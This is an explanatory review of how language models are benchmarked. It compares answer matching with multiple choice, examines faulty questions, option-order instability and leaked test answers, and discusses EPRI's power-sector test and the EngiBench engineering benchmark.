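Test makers chose multiple choice because free text was hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues argue that this is no longer a good reason, and they propose answer matching instead. The model under test receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, which is the correct option from the multiple-choice version, and checks whether the two answers match. The model's answer may be worded differently and may be more specific than the reference, but it must include everything in the reference, and any number must be within 1%.

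The prompt tells the matcher not to judge whether the answer is correct. This makes its job much easier, because recognizing that 0.0055 kV equals 5.5 V takes no knowledge of three-phase circuits. A model that grades without a reference answer, often called an LLM judge, has to be able to solve the problem itself.

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues needed a measure of how closely each one agrees with the true grades. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, a useless grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the true grades 70% of the time. Scott's π removes the agreement that chance would produce:

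π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

Here P_o is the observed agreement, P_e is the agreement expected by chance, and p and q are the shares of answers that the two gradings mark as correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the useless grader, p is 1 and q is 0.7, so P_e is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

They first tried this on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from Alibaba.

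| Grading method | Agreement with true grades (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option the tested model finds most probable after reading only the question | 0.07 |

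A tiny model that checked responses against the reference answer did far better than a judge model about 400 times its size that didn't have the reference answer. For standard multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right with options but couldn't answer without them.

Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the method's π was only 0.43. With accuracies near one half, that π means the method gave the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy estimate was still close because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

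The 0.26 suggests that how well the model chose letters was a poor guide to how well it wrote answers. Marking errors don't explain the figure, because computers mark the letters perfectly. Someone who only wants to know whether a model would pass a multiple-choice exam can still rely on the exam. The figure comes from a single small model.

Most textbook questions don't have answers that a program can check, so Chandak and colleagues also graded by hand about 800 free-form responses to each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The responses came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Two of the researchers compared them with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. Recent matchers, even small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. But the graders and the matchers relied on the same reference answers,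 so an error in those answers would have affected both sets of grades.

When the answer options were removed, models lost more than 20 points on the GPQA Diamond questions that still make sense without them. The best of the 17 models scored 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement on a test that had looked nearly saturated.

The rankings changed as well. Small chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their own answers. Some open models dropped, including Gemma 3 27B and a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. These models are now old, but the result matters to a company that uses a multiple-choice set to choose which model to buy.

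Removing the options changed the order of the models. Balepur and Rudinger's new questions kept the options but made the clues useless, and the order stayed almost the same. The options therefore probably help in ways that have little to do with clues, for example by showing what form the answer should take or by revealing that a calculation has gone wrong.

Answer matching was also no more expensive than multiple choice. Models write longer responses when they see options, because they first solve the problem and then, if their result isn't listed, try again or go through the options one by one. For the 17 models, this extra text cost about as much as the matcher, or more.

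### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following statements is correct?" has no answer until the statements appear, and other questions become too vague. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate whether the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro could be answered without options, and about 5,500 passed. They then checked 800 of those by hand and kept the 493 that were specific enough and had a single right answer. From GPQA Diamond, they kept 126 of 198 questions. Raman and colleagues, who used simpler filters based on the wording, kept 7,130 questions from MMLU-Pro.

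A free-form score therefore comes from a different and smaller test. Questions with numerical answers remain more often, so engineering, mathematics and physics keep more of their questions than law or history. Within engineering, this favors calculations such as the cable question. It probably removes more of the questions that ask for the best of several protection schemes or the most likely cause of a fault, which are closer to engineering judgment.

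*DatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that read images, leaves some questions as multiple choice because of the same difficulty. When the task is to count the objects in a crowded picture, for example, the options show that a rough estimate, such as tens or hundreds, is enough. Without them, a model could be marked wrong for a sensible estimate.

Answer matching also has limits. If three cable sizes would all be acceptable, the reference has to list all three, or the matcher will reject good answers. Answer matching is also poorly suited to work such as writing code or a proof, where running or checking the result is a better test than comparing it with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get a matcher to accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

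### The gap when only the format changes

The best measurement for calculation problems comes from atmospheric science, which shares much of its physics with engineering. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, took 670 four-option problems based on graduate textbooks. They gave them to models once with the options and once without. In the second case the model had to write a short program that calculated the answer. These are the results for the three models they tested both ways themselves:

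| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options, within 5% | Without options, within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (without reasoning) | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |

Gaps of 20 to 38 points remain even after correcting for guessing and applying the most generous tolerance, 20%. That tolerance is so wide that in the cable question it would accept both the answer calculated without reactance and the one calculated with the single-phase formula. Strict marking of near misses therefore explains little of the gap.

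Faulty answer keys explain more of the gap between the two formats. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates the problems came from. When the problems from those templates were excluded, free-form scores rose by 6 to 18 points and multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. A model can often still pick a wrong key from a list of options, but it is unlikely to calculate one. On the remaining problems, the gap shrank to 12 to 27 points, depending on the model.

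The responses show how answer options let models get credit despite wrong calculations. Models often arrived at the same wrong value in both formats and, when they had options, chose the nearest one. Some wrote that their result wasn't on the list. Problems with several parts widened the gap between the formats, because one correct letter earned the mark even if the model's program got one of the parts wrong. Writing a program seems to have made little difference for strong models, whose scores with and without code were within about 3 points of each other on a separate set of problems.

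That separate set also shows that strong models can do well without options. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 97.6% of its 436 textbook problems, which Ran and colleagues had checked for a single, verifiable answer. The problems differ from those behind the table, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that some of the loss on older question sets comes from unclear questions that models could get right only because the options supplied missing information.

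The gap varies by subject and model. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the gap on news questions was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. An average gap can also conceal cases where a model does worse with options. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), which asked five commercial models about long recordings in both formats, a model was right only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. On one question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when given options.

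Answer options can lower a model's overall score. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small Gemma model had to decide how urgently patients needed care. It got 72% right when answering in its own words and 55% when choosing from lettered options. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of urgency, the score with options rose to 70%, so most of the loss came from how the letters had been assigned.

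### A test for the electric power sector

The largest comparison of this kind in an engineering field comes from EPRI, the power industry's research institute. According to the American Public Power Association, 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, using public sources that included EPRI's own reports. Models first answer multiple-choice questions from memory, then answer the same questions with web search, and finally write short answers to open-ended questions.

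The scoring gives more weight to harder questions. One meant for an early-career engineer counts once, one for an experienced engineer twice, and one for a specialist three times. Each model took the test three times, and the median counted. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from November 2025, has the results for four models that were then among the best:

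| Model | Options, no search | Options and web search | Open-ended and web search | Fall from the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 points |

Accuracy falls by about 27 points on average when the answer options are removed. Web search added at most 4 points. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) reports that the top models scored between 46% and 71% on the open-ended questions meant for specialists, and concludes that multiple choice overstates real-world performance. The EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses in which errors are easy to spot and do little harm, such as drafting and summarizing, and to have engineers review anything that affects safety or compliance.

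Newer models would probably score higher on both kinds of question. EPRI now adds them to a live site, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which still lists as one of its main findings that open-ended questions are harder for models than multiple-choice ones.

### How much of the fall is due to format

The 27-point difference cannot be attributed to removing the options alone, because the two phases also differed in their questions and grading. The American Public Power Association describes the open-ended questions as "the same questions", but according to a later EPRI graphic, only a subset of the multiple-choice questions became open-ended. Web search was available in both phases.

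Lucky guesses explain a small part of the gap. If the questions had four options, correcting the 88% score for guessing gives 84%, which removes 4 of the 27 points.

The choice of questions could matter more, depending on how many the institute rewrote. Leaving the weights aside, a score of 88% means that the model missed 12 questions in every 100. If half of the questions became open-ended and that half included all the missed ones, the model's multiple-choice score on it would be 76%, so the selection could explain at most 12 points of the fall. If only a quarter became open-ended, that score would be 52%, and the selection could in principle explain the whole fall. Such an extreme selection is unlikely, but the rewritten questions may well have been harder than average.

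Another set of scores suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports that GPT-5 got 63% on the hardest open-ended questions, compared with 67% on all of them. If each level had the same number of questions, the hardest ones would make up half the total, and GPT-5 would have scored about 71% on the rest, still 17 points below its score with options. This estimate is rough because the actual mix of levels may be different.

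Grading could also have lowered the scores, because a program that grades written answers, unlike one that checks letters, can reject a correct answer in unexpected words. The institute grades automatically with Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, and can have experts review difficult cases. If the grader wrongly rejected one correct answer in ten, a model that answered 70% of the questions correctly would score 63%. Chandak and colleagues found that good automatic graders rarely make such mistakes, but they had first removed every question that was vague or had more than one right answer. Questions about running a power system often have more than one defensible answer, so the risk of rejecting a correct one is probably greater here than in a textbook set.

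The studies that kept the questions the same offer the best comparison. Ran and colleagues found a gap of 12 to 27 points on sound problems after correcting for guessing, and Chandak and colleagues found a fall of more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond. If the effect is similar for the power questions, removing the options would account for roughly half or more of their 27-point fall, and possibly nearly all of it. The scores therefore support the claim that models do considerably worse on these questions without options, but not that removing the options lowers scores by exactly 27 points.

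The differences between the models are harder to attribute to the questions or the scoring, since all four models answered the same questions under the same scoring rules. With options and web search, they all scored 88%, but on the open-ended questions they ranged from 52% to 67%. Grok 4 may have lost some marks because the grader handled its style of answer badly. Even so, a utility with only the multiple-choice results would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

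EPRI could settle most of this with data it already has by reporting each model's multiple-choice score on only the questions it rewrote as open-ended. To settle the rest, engineers could regrade a few hundred of the open-ended answers by hand and count how many correct ones the grading program marked wrong.

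## Faulty questions, option order and leaked answers

Some errors in a multiple-choice score come from the question set rather than the format. Badly written questions tend to lower scores, and leaked answers can raise them. Reordering the options can change many of a model's answers without changing its score. Test makers can check for all these problems, but the repairs work better for some than for others.

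### Faulty questions

Teachers have long checked multiple-choice questions against written rules. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check AI benchmarks against 19 such rules from education research. The most important rules require clear wording, plausible wrong options and exactly one best answer. Others forbid clues, such as a correct option that repeats words from the question. Some are minor, such as putting numbers in ascending order.

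To find leaks, the program also searches Google for the question and its correct answer, and GPT-5 checks whether the same question appears in the results. To find shortcuts, three models try to answer from the options alone and also guess what the question was. The program reports a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

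Balepur and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with 8,042 human ones. The best models agreed with people on 82% of the shortcut verdicts, 82% of the rule verdicts for AI benchmarks and 71% of the leak verdicts. When the program reported a leak, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many leaks that people had found. It did worst on ordinary student exams, which rarely break the rules. The best single model agreed with people on 86% of the verdicts for those exams, while approving every question would have scored 93%. The published figures imply that about 70% of the violations it reported in those exams were false alarms, so test makers should use the program to choose questions for expert review rather than to decide which ones to delete.

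The team then audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The average MMLU question broke two or three of the 19 rules. HellaSwag questions, which are partly machine-written and describe everyday scenes, broke about eight on average. Questions from real exams had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or models, but they were more often found online.

Ten models averaged 83% on questions that broke at most one question-writing rule and 75% on the rest. In SuperGPQA, the set with the most engineering, the averages were 57% and 45%. Bad writing may not explain that whole gap. A common violation in SuperGPQA is listing numerical options out of order, and questions with numerical options usually require calculation, which could make them harder anyway.

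Removing the questions with two or more violations also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less. But Gemini led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, so the result mainly shows that close rankings change easily. Removing leaked questions or shortcuts did not change the order of the ten models.

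Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro's extra distractors made the test harder, as intended, but by the program's count the share of questions with more than one defensible answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22%. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the machine-written distractors, "does not change", means the same thing. When Balepur and colleagues asked three leading models to rewrite faulty TruthfulQA questions, more than half of the rewrites contained a new error.

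A statistical check can find faults that a reader misses. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend item response theory, which exam boards use to study their questions. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all three from the answers of many models. Suppose only one model in ten gets a question right. If it is the strongest model, the question is probably just hard. If it is the weakest, a comes out negative, and the key is probably wrong or the wording ambiguous. The plain success rate is 10% in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

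### Option order

A model can get the same score when the answer options are reordered and still change many of its answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions with the options in one order, then in another, and scores 80% both times. It may have got 60 questions right both times, 20 only in the first order and 20 only in the second, so its answer changed on 40 questions. In general, a model with accuracy a in both orders could be right both times on as few as 2a − 1 of the questions.

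Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured how often models change their answers when the options are reordered. They gave four small models 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each question appeared in every rotation of its options, so the correct answer appeared once in each position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model didn't choose the same option in every rotation. RStd is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the positions of the correct answer. A model that favors option A, for example, is more accurate when the correct answer is there, which raises its RStd.

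These are the MMLU results when the models gave only a letter and when they reasoned first:

| Model | Letter only: accuracy | Flip rate | RStd (points) | With reasoning: accuracy | Flip rate | RStd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 86.8% | 21.3% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 75.3% | 33.8% | 3.6 |
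| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.8 |

Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate wherever the correct option was placed, but reordering the options changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. The effects of position must have differed between questions and cancelled out. Llama scored 59%, but it gave a consistent answer on only 45% of the questions, so it was right in every order on at most 45%. Reasoning raised its accuracy and nearly removed its preference for certain positions, but the model changed its answer about as often as before.

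Some flips are ordinary variation, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even with randomness set to zero. Hanna and Feng asked 100 MMLU questions four times each, keeping the options in the same order. When giving only a letter, GPT-4.1 mini never changed its answer and Llama changed its answer on 10 questions, so most of the letter-only flips for these two models come from the option order. When Llama reasoned first, it changed its answer on 27 questions, so up to about half of its flips with reasoning could be noise.

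Several corrections made answers more stable without making them more accurate. One was to show the model each option alone and have it rate the option from 0 to 100, so option order can't affect the ratings. Accuracy fell in five of the eight combinations of model and test. Qwen and Llama often gave two options the same top score, and for about a fifth of the MMLU questions an arbitrary tie-break determined whether their answer was marked correct. This method also can't handle "all of the above", because the model doesn't see the other options.

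Another correction hid the options, had the model write an answer, and used a program to pick the option with the most similar text. The flip rate was zero by design, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell to 47%. Answer matching uses a language model for the comparison, so this result isn't evidence against it. When Hanna and Feng had the model itself match its written answer to an option, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell from 20% to 13% with no clear change in accuracy. But on the science questions, the same method made Qwen and Llama less accurate and less stable.

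The most accurate method in seven of the eight combinations was to have the model reason in all four orders and take the majority answer. This raised Llama's MMLU score to 70.7%. However, it takes four times as many requests and differs from ordinary use, in which a person asks once. Reporting the flip rate alongside the accuracy would therefore help a company choosing a model. The four models in this study are small, and nearly all the questions had four options, so the size of the effect in leading models or on ten-option tests remains unknown.

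### Leaked answers

If a model's training data contained a test question and its answer, the model may get the question right without being able to solve it. Training on a textbook chapter about the subject is not a flaw in the test, because the model has learned the material much as a student does.

Textbook questions are especially exposed to leaks. Publishers reuse many problems across editions, and solution manuals circulate online. Course sites post worked answers to homework, and candidates discuss past papers on exam forums. Balepur and colleagues found many exam questions on flashcard and tutoring sites. Developers also deliberately collect such material for training. *MegaScience* (2025) presents a training set of 651,000 questions with reference answers from 12,800 university science textbooks. *Logics-STEM* (2026) lists GPQA itself among the sources of its training questions, along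 with JEEBench, which comes from India's engineering entrance exam.

The usual test for a leak is an overlap search. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of web text that finds any exact string within seconds. They cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and calculated

η = pieces found in the web text / all pieces

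They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80% and "clean" if it was below 20%. Estimates for MMLU vary widely with the method:

| Study | Where it searched | What counted as a leak | Share of MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Large collections of web text | At least 80% of the pieces match exactly | 9% to 28%, depending on the collection |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | Results from the search service Tavily | Over 30% of eight-word sequences match, and the exact answer appears | 13.8% |
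| Balepur and colleagues | Google results | GPT-5 finds the same or nearly the same question | 45% |

The middle figure, from *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026), is probably too low, because Tavily was much worse than Google at finding leaks that people had found when Balepur and colleagues compared search services. Reddy M and Karmakar found 4 of their 9 electrical engineering questions online with answers, one of the highest shares of any subject. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 14% to 79%.

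It is harder to tell how much leaks raise scores. In the BenchMarker audit, the ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the others. But widely copied questions may be easier. The models also did better on leaked questions in only 4 of the 12 benchmarks, and on SuperGPQA they averaged almost the same on leaked and unleaked questions. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing suspected leaks hardly changed most scores of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, although such a small model may memorize less than a large one.

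Reddy M and Karmakar also tested directly for memorization. They hid one wrong option and asked six models to write it. The models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time on average, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions. But some options are easy to infer from the others. Some MMLU questions have options such as "Wrong, Wrong" and "Wrong, Not wrong", and anyone who sees three of these can write the fourth. The study's headline figure is that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, but this includes cases in which a model filled in a single missing word, which can often be guessed from context. The figure is therefore weak evidence that models had memorized most of the test.

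Developers use overlap searches to remove test questions before training, but an exact search misses a reworded question. Changing the numbers in the cable question would change most of the 50-character pieces but not the method of solution. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and records of discussions can also lead a model to the answer after the original question is removed.

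Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words, then applied the cleaning methods that several developers have published. No single method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The search covered programming problems, so the figure for engineering could differ.

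Private question sets, such as Cisco's exam banks and the Philippine mining course's unpublished questions, avoid the search for leaks. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber point out that newer training data can still overlap with a private set. Testing risks leaking the questions, since the tester usually has to send them to the model's developer. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. The BenchMarker team, for instance, couldn't audit the hidden test questions of some benchmarks and had to use the public validation questions.

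Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had never seen, while a related test showed no gain. If a public test leaks into training data, scores on a private set written in the same style could therefore rise too, in which case comparing the two scores would not reveal the leak.

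Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber favor "live" tests, which replace their questions regularly, as exam boards do. The test maker must then keep paying experts to write questions and show that each new set is as hard as the last. For a textbook set, changing the numbers is cheaper than writing new problems and prevents a model from repeating a memorized answer, but a model that has memorized the solution can still apply the same steps to the new numbers.

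### What repair can achieve

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue that the multiple-choice format is flawed but worth fixing, because it is easy to score and suits real tasks that consist of comparing proposed answers. They advise test makers to start with the ability they want to test. If that ability corresponds to a real task, such as coding, they recommend using the task instead. If multiple choice suits the purpose, they recommend finding fresh material, checking each question against written rules and writing all the options in the same way, so that the correct one doesn't stand out.

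They also suggest scoring that discourages guessing. One method lets the model leave a question blank and subtracts points for a wrong answer. With k options and a penalty of 1/(k − 1), a blind guess earns nothing on average:

(1/k) · 1 − ((k − 1)/k) · 1/(k − 1) = 0

With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. Unlike the correction for guessing applied afterwards, this scoring rewards a model for identifying questions it can't answer reliably, which matters when an engineer has to decide whether to check its work.

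Another suggestion is to make the model explain its choice. In the cable question, the explanation could reveal that a solver ignored the power factor and still arrived at 5.5 V. Raman and colleagues found that the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its actual mistake, so distractors alone are less informative than they seem.

A question set with all these repairs still tests choosing an answer rather than producing one. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber cite evidence that models good at choosing answers aren't always good at producing them. Education research also suggests that multiple-choice questions suit testing recall, understanding and application of knowledge, but are hard to write for testing analysis, evaluation or creation.

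Correcting the three defects in the cable question would make it fairer, but the question would still specify the cable. A more ambitious version could describe four cables, with their prices and diameters, and ask which is the cheapest one that meets the wiring rules and fits the existing duct. Engineers do make such comparisons, but the person who wrote the question has already done much of the design work by finding four candidates and deciding which facts about the pump house matter.

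## Engineering problems rewritten to separate memory, knowledge and calculation

A model may get the cable question wrong because it hasn't learned the three-phase formula, has learned it but fails to identify it as the one to use, or sets up the calculation correctly but makes an arithmetic error. It may also get the question right because it memorized the answer. Researchers can separate these causes by changing only one feature of a problem and comparing the scores.

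The cable question allows three such changes. The first is to alter the numbers, for example to 130 A over 60 m at a power factor of 0.8. The voltage drop becomes 5.0 V, so a model that still answers 5.5 V is probably repeating something it has seen. The second change is to print the formula above the question, which helps a model that didn't know it or didn't think of it. The third removes the cable and asks only for the value of

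√3 · 130 · 0.06 · (0.40 · 0.8 + 0.08 · 0.6)

A model that gets the calculation wrong has made an arithmetic error. If it gets the calculation right but fails the version that describes a cable, it has trouble turning a description into an equation. Any model may get a single question wrong by chance, so diagnosing these weaknesses requires hundreds of problems rewritten in the same way.

### EngiBench and its three levels

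*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 1,760 problems: 939 in systems and control, 467 in chemical and biological engineering, and 354 in physical and structural engineering. The problems with a definite answer come from university courses and public benchmarks, including MMLU and SuperGPQA. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare each response with a reference answer and allow a difference of 2% in complex calculations. In a hand check of 300 problems, each grader was right more than 98% of the time.

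The set has three levels of difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with a drone. A Level 1 problem requires one formula. For example, if the drone draws 200 W for 30 minutes, it uses 200 W × 1,800 s, or 360,000 joules, of energy.

A Level 2 problem takes several steps. The drone must fly 6 km at 30 km/h, drawing 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. The solver must decide whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery can support the trip. Each half takes 6 minutes, so the drone uses 21.6 Wh uphill and 18 Wh on the flat, or 39.6 Wh in all. The battery holds 88.8 Wh, which is enough. A solver who overlooks the hill gets 36 Wh and reaches the same answer, so the question would be a better test if the solver had to give the energy used.

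The Level 3 task is to design a drone system for urban deliveries that balances range, payload and cost, and to justify the choices. The task has no single right answer.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model write three versions of every Level 1 and Level 2 problem, and people then checked them. The perturbed version changes the wording, the numbers or both. The knowledge-added version lists the formulas, constants and unit conversions that the problem needs. The third version removes the engineering context and leaves only the mathematics.

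### Reading the changes in score

The 16 models in the study date from early 2025 or before. The table gives their average accuracy on each version, along with that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which showed the largest swings:

| | Original | Perturbed | Knowledge added | Pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, average | 82.9% | 81.5% | 85.5% | 89.4% |
| Level 2, average | 66.6% | 61.6% | 68.6% | 79.2% |
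| Level 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 37.3% | 53.9% | 69.4% |

At Level 2, Qwen's score fell 11.4 points when the problems were perturbed, which suggests that some of its original success depended on familiar wording or numbers. Adding the required knowledge to the perturbed problems raised the score 16.6 points, so Qwen seems to have lacked some formulas or not recalled them when it needed them. Restating the problems as pure mathematics raised it another 15.5 points, which suggests that Qwen also had trouble turning a description into an equation. It still missed 31% of the purely mathematical problems. Apart from any problems that were rewritten incorrectly, those failures are mostly errors in calculation.

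Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed little. It fell 1.2 points on the perturbed problems, then rose 2.4 and 2.5. The model already scored above 80% at Level 2, and neither memorized questions nor missing formulas seem to explain much of its result. A company could tell from the original scores that Gemini was better than Qwen, but it would need the rewrites to learn that a formula sheet might help Qwen considerably and Gemini very little.

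These diagnoses are less clear-cut than the design suggests, partly because the perturbed problems may be harder than the originals. The model that rewrote them was told to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct. Some of Qwen's 11.4-point loss could therefore reflect difficulty rather than memory.

The gain from added knowledge also depends on which score is the baseline. Zhou and colleagues measure Qwen's 16.6-point gain from its score on the perturbed problems. But they say all three rewrites were made from the original problem, and their dataset has knowledge-added versions of both the original and the perturbed one. If Qwen's 53.9% with added knowledge comes from the original problems, it should be compared with its 48.7% on those problems, and the gain is only 5 points. The average gain at Level 2 would also shrink, from 7 points to 2.

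The mathematical version removes reasoning as well as context. In one example, a platform 2 m wide sinks 0.01 m under a load of 60 kg, and the solver must find its length. In the rewrite, the solver only has to calculate x = 60/(2 · 0.01 · 1,000). The person who wrote it had already recognized that the platform displaces water equal in weight to its load, and had set up the equation. The step from the second rewrite to the third therefore combines understanding the situation, choosing the principle and setting up the equation, and comparing scores on the two versions can't separate these skills.

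Perturbing the problems still lowered scores much more at Level 2 than at Level 1, by an average of 5.0 points compared with 1.4. Models that handle a one-step formula with any numbers are less reliable when they have to link several steps. Adding formulas helped most in chemical and biological engineering and did little in systems and control, where the models were weakest.

### Open-ended problems

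Level 3 has 43 problems from university modeling competitions held between 2010 and 2024. Zhou and colleagues started with nearly 1,000 problems and kept those that had official marking criteria and didn't depend on complex diagrams or large tables. For each problem, they turned the criteria into a rubric, a list of items checked separately. The rubric awards up to 10 points for each of four abilities: finding the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing competing goals and handling uncertainty. The same two models scored the answers, and people with engineering backgrounds reviewed and corrected the scores.

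In one problem, the task is to find how many weather stations can share their data within eight minutes with at least a 97% chance of success, when some stations' transmissions fail a fifth of the time. A response that averaged 1.25 points used a simple count of messages and did not account for resending the failed ones. Another problem concerns the pens on a sheep farm. A response that averaged almost 9.5 points treated pregnancies and litter sizes as uncertain, and set out a simulation of 1,000 scenarios to weigh the cost of empty pens against that of a shortage.

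Human experts averaged 8.74. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 7.11, followed by GPT-4.1 Mini with 6.79 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 6.66. All 16 models together averaged 5.37. GPT-4.1 was also one of the graders, but this doesn't seem to have raised its score, because human graders working alone gave it slightly more, 7.21.

The comparison favors the human teams. Their answers to the original problems were prize-winning competition entries, which judges had already selected by much the same criteria. The teams also had days to work, while each model had one attempt. The 1.6-point gap therefore shows that GPT-4.1 did worse than excellent student teams, but it doesn't show that the model would do worse than an average engineer.

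Rewording the Level 3 problems lowered the models' average score only from 5.37 to 5.34, and Zhou and colleagues see no sign of contamination in that result. But the rewrites kept all the numbers and the full solution path, so a model trained on a published winning entry could still have used it.

### How well structured scores predict open-ended ones

Models that were more accurate on the structured problems of Levels 1 and 2 generally also scored higher on Level 3. This correlation is the main evidence that tests of engineering knowledge partly predict open-ended performance. It makes sense, since a model that can't calculate a drone's energy use is unlikely to design a good delivery system.

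The correlation is less useful for choosing between good models. The 16 models ranged from small 7-billion-parameter models to some of the strongest available at the time, and scores on almost any two tests of ability would correlate across such a wide range. The order changed nearer the top. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders at Level 2 but came fifth at Level 3, behind GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all did better at Level 3 than expected from their structured scores.

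The clearest exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which did well on the structured problems but averaged only 3.77 at Level 3, the second-lowest score and lower than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's. On one problem it scored zero for weighing competing goals because it discussed no trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 scored 7.5. EngiBench's structured problems require the model to produce an answer, so a multiple-choice score could be a weaker predictor of Level 3 performance than a score on those problems.

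No later study seems to have run the newest models on Level 3. *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Level 3 to test GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were already old, in a system where one copy of a model proposes a mathematical design, another criticizes it for ignoring the data, and a third part writes and runs the code. DeepSeek-R1 earned 34.5% of the rubric points with a direct prompt and 67.9% inside the system. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier scores out of 10, but they show that the same model can nearly double its score when other software organizes its work.

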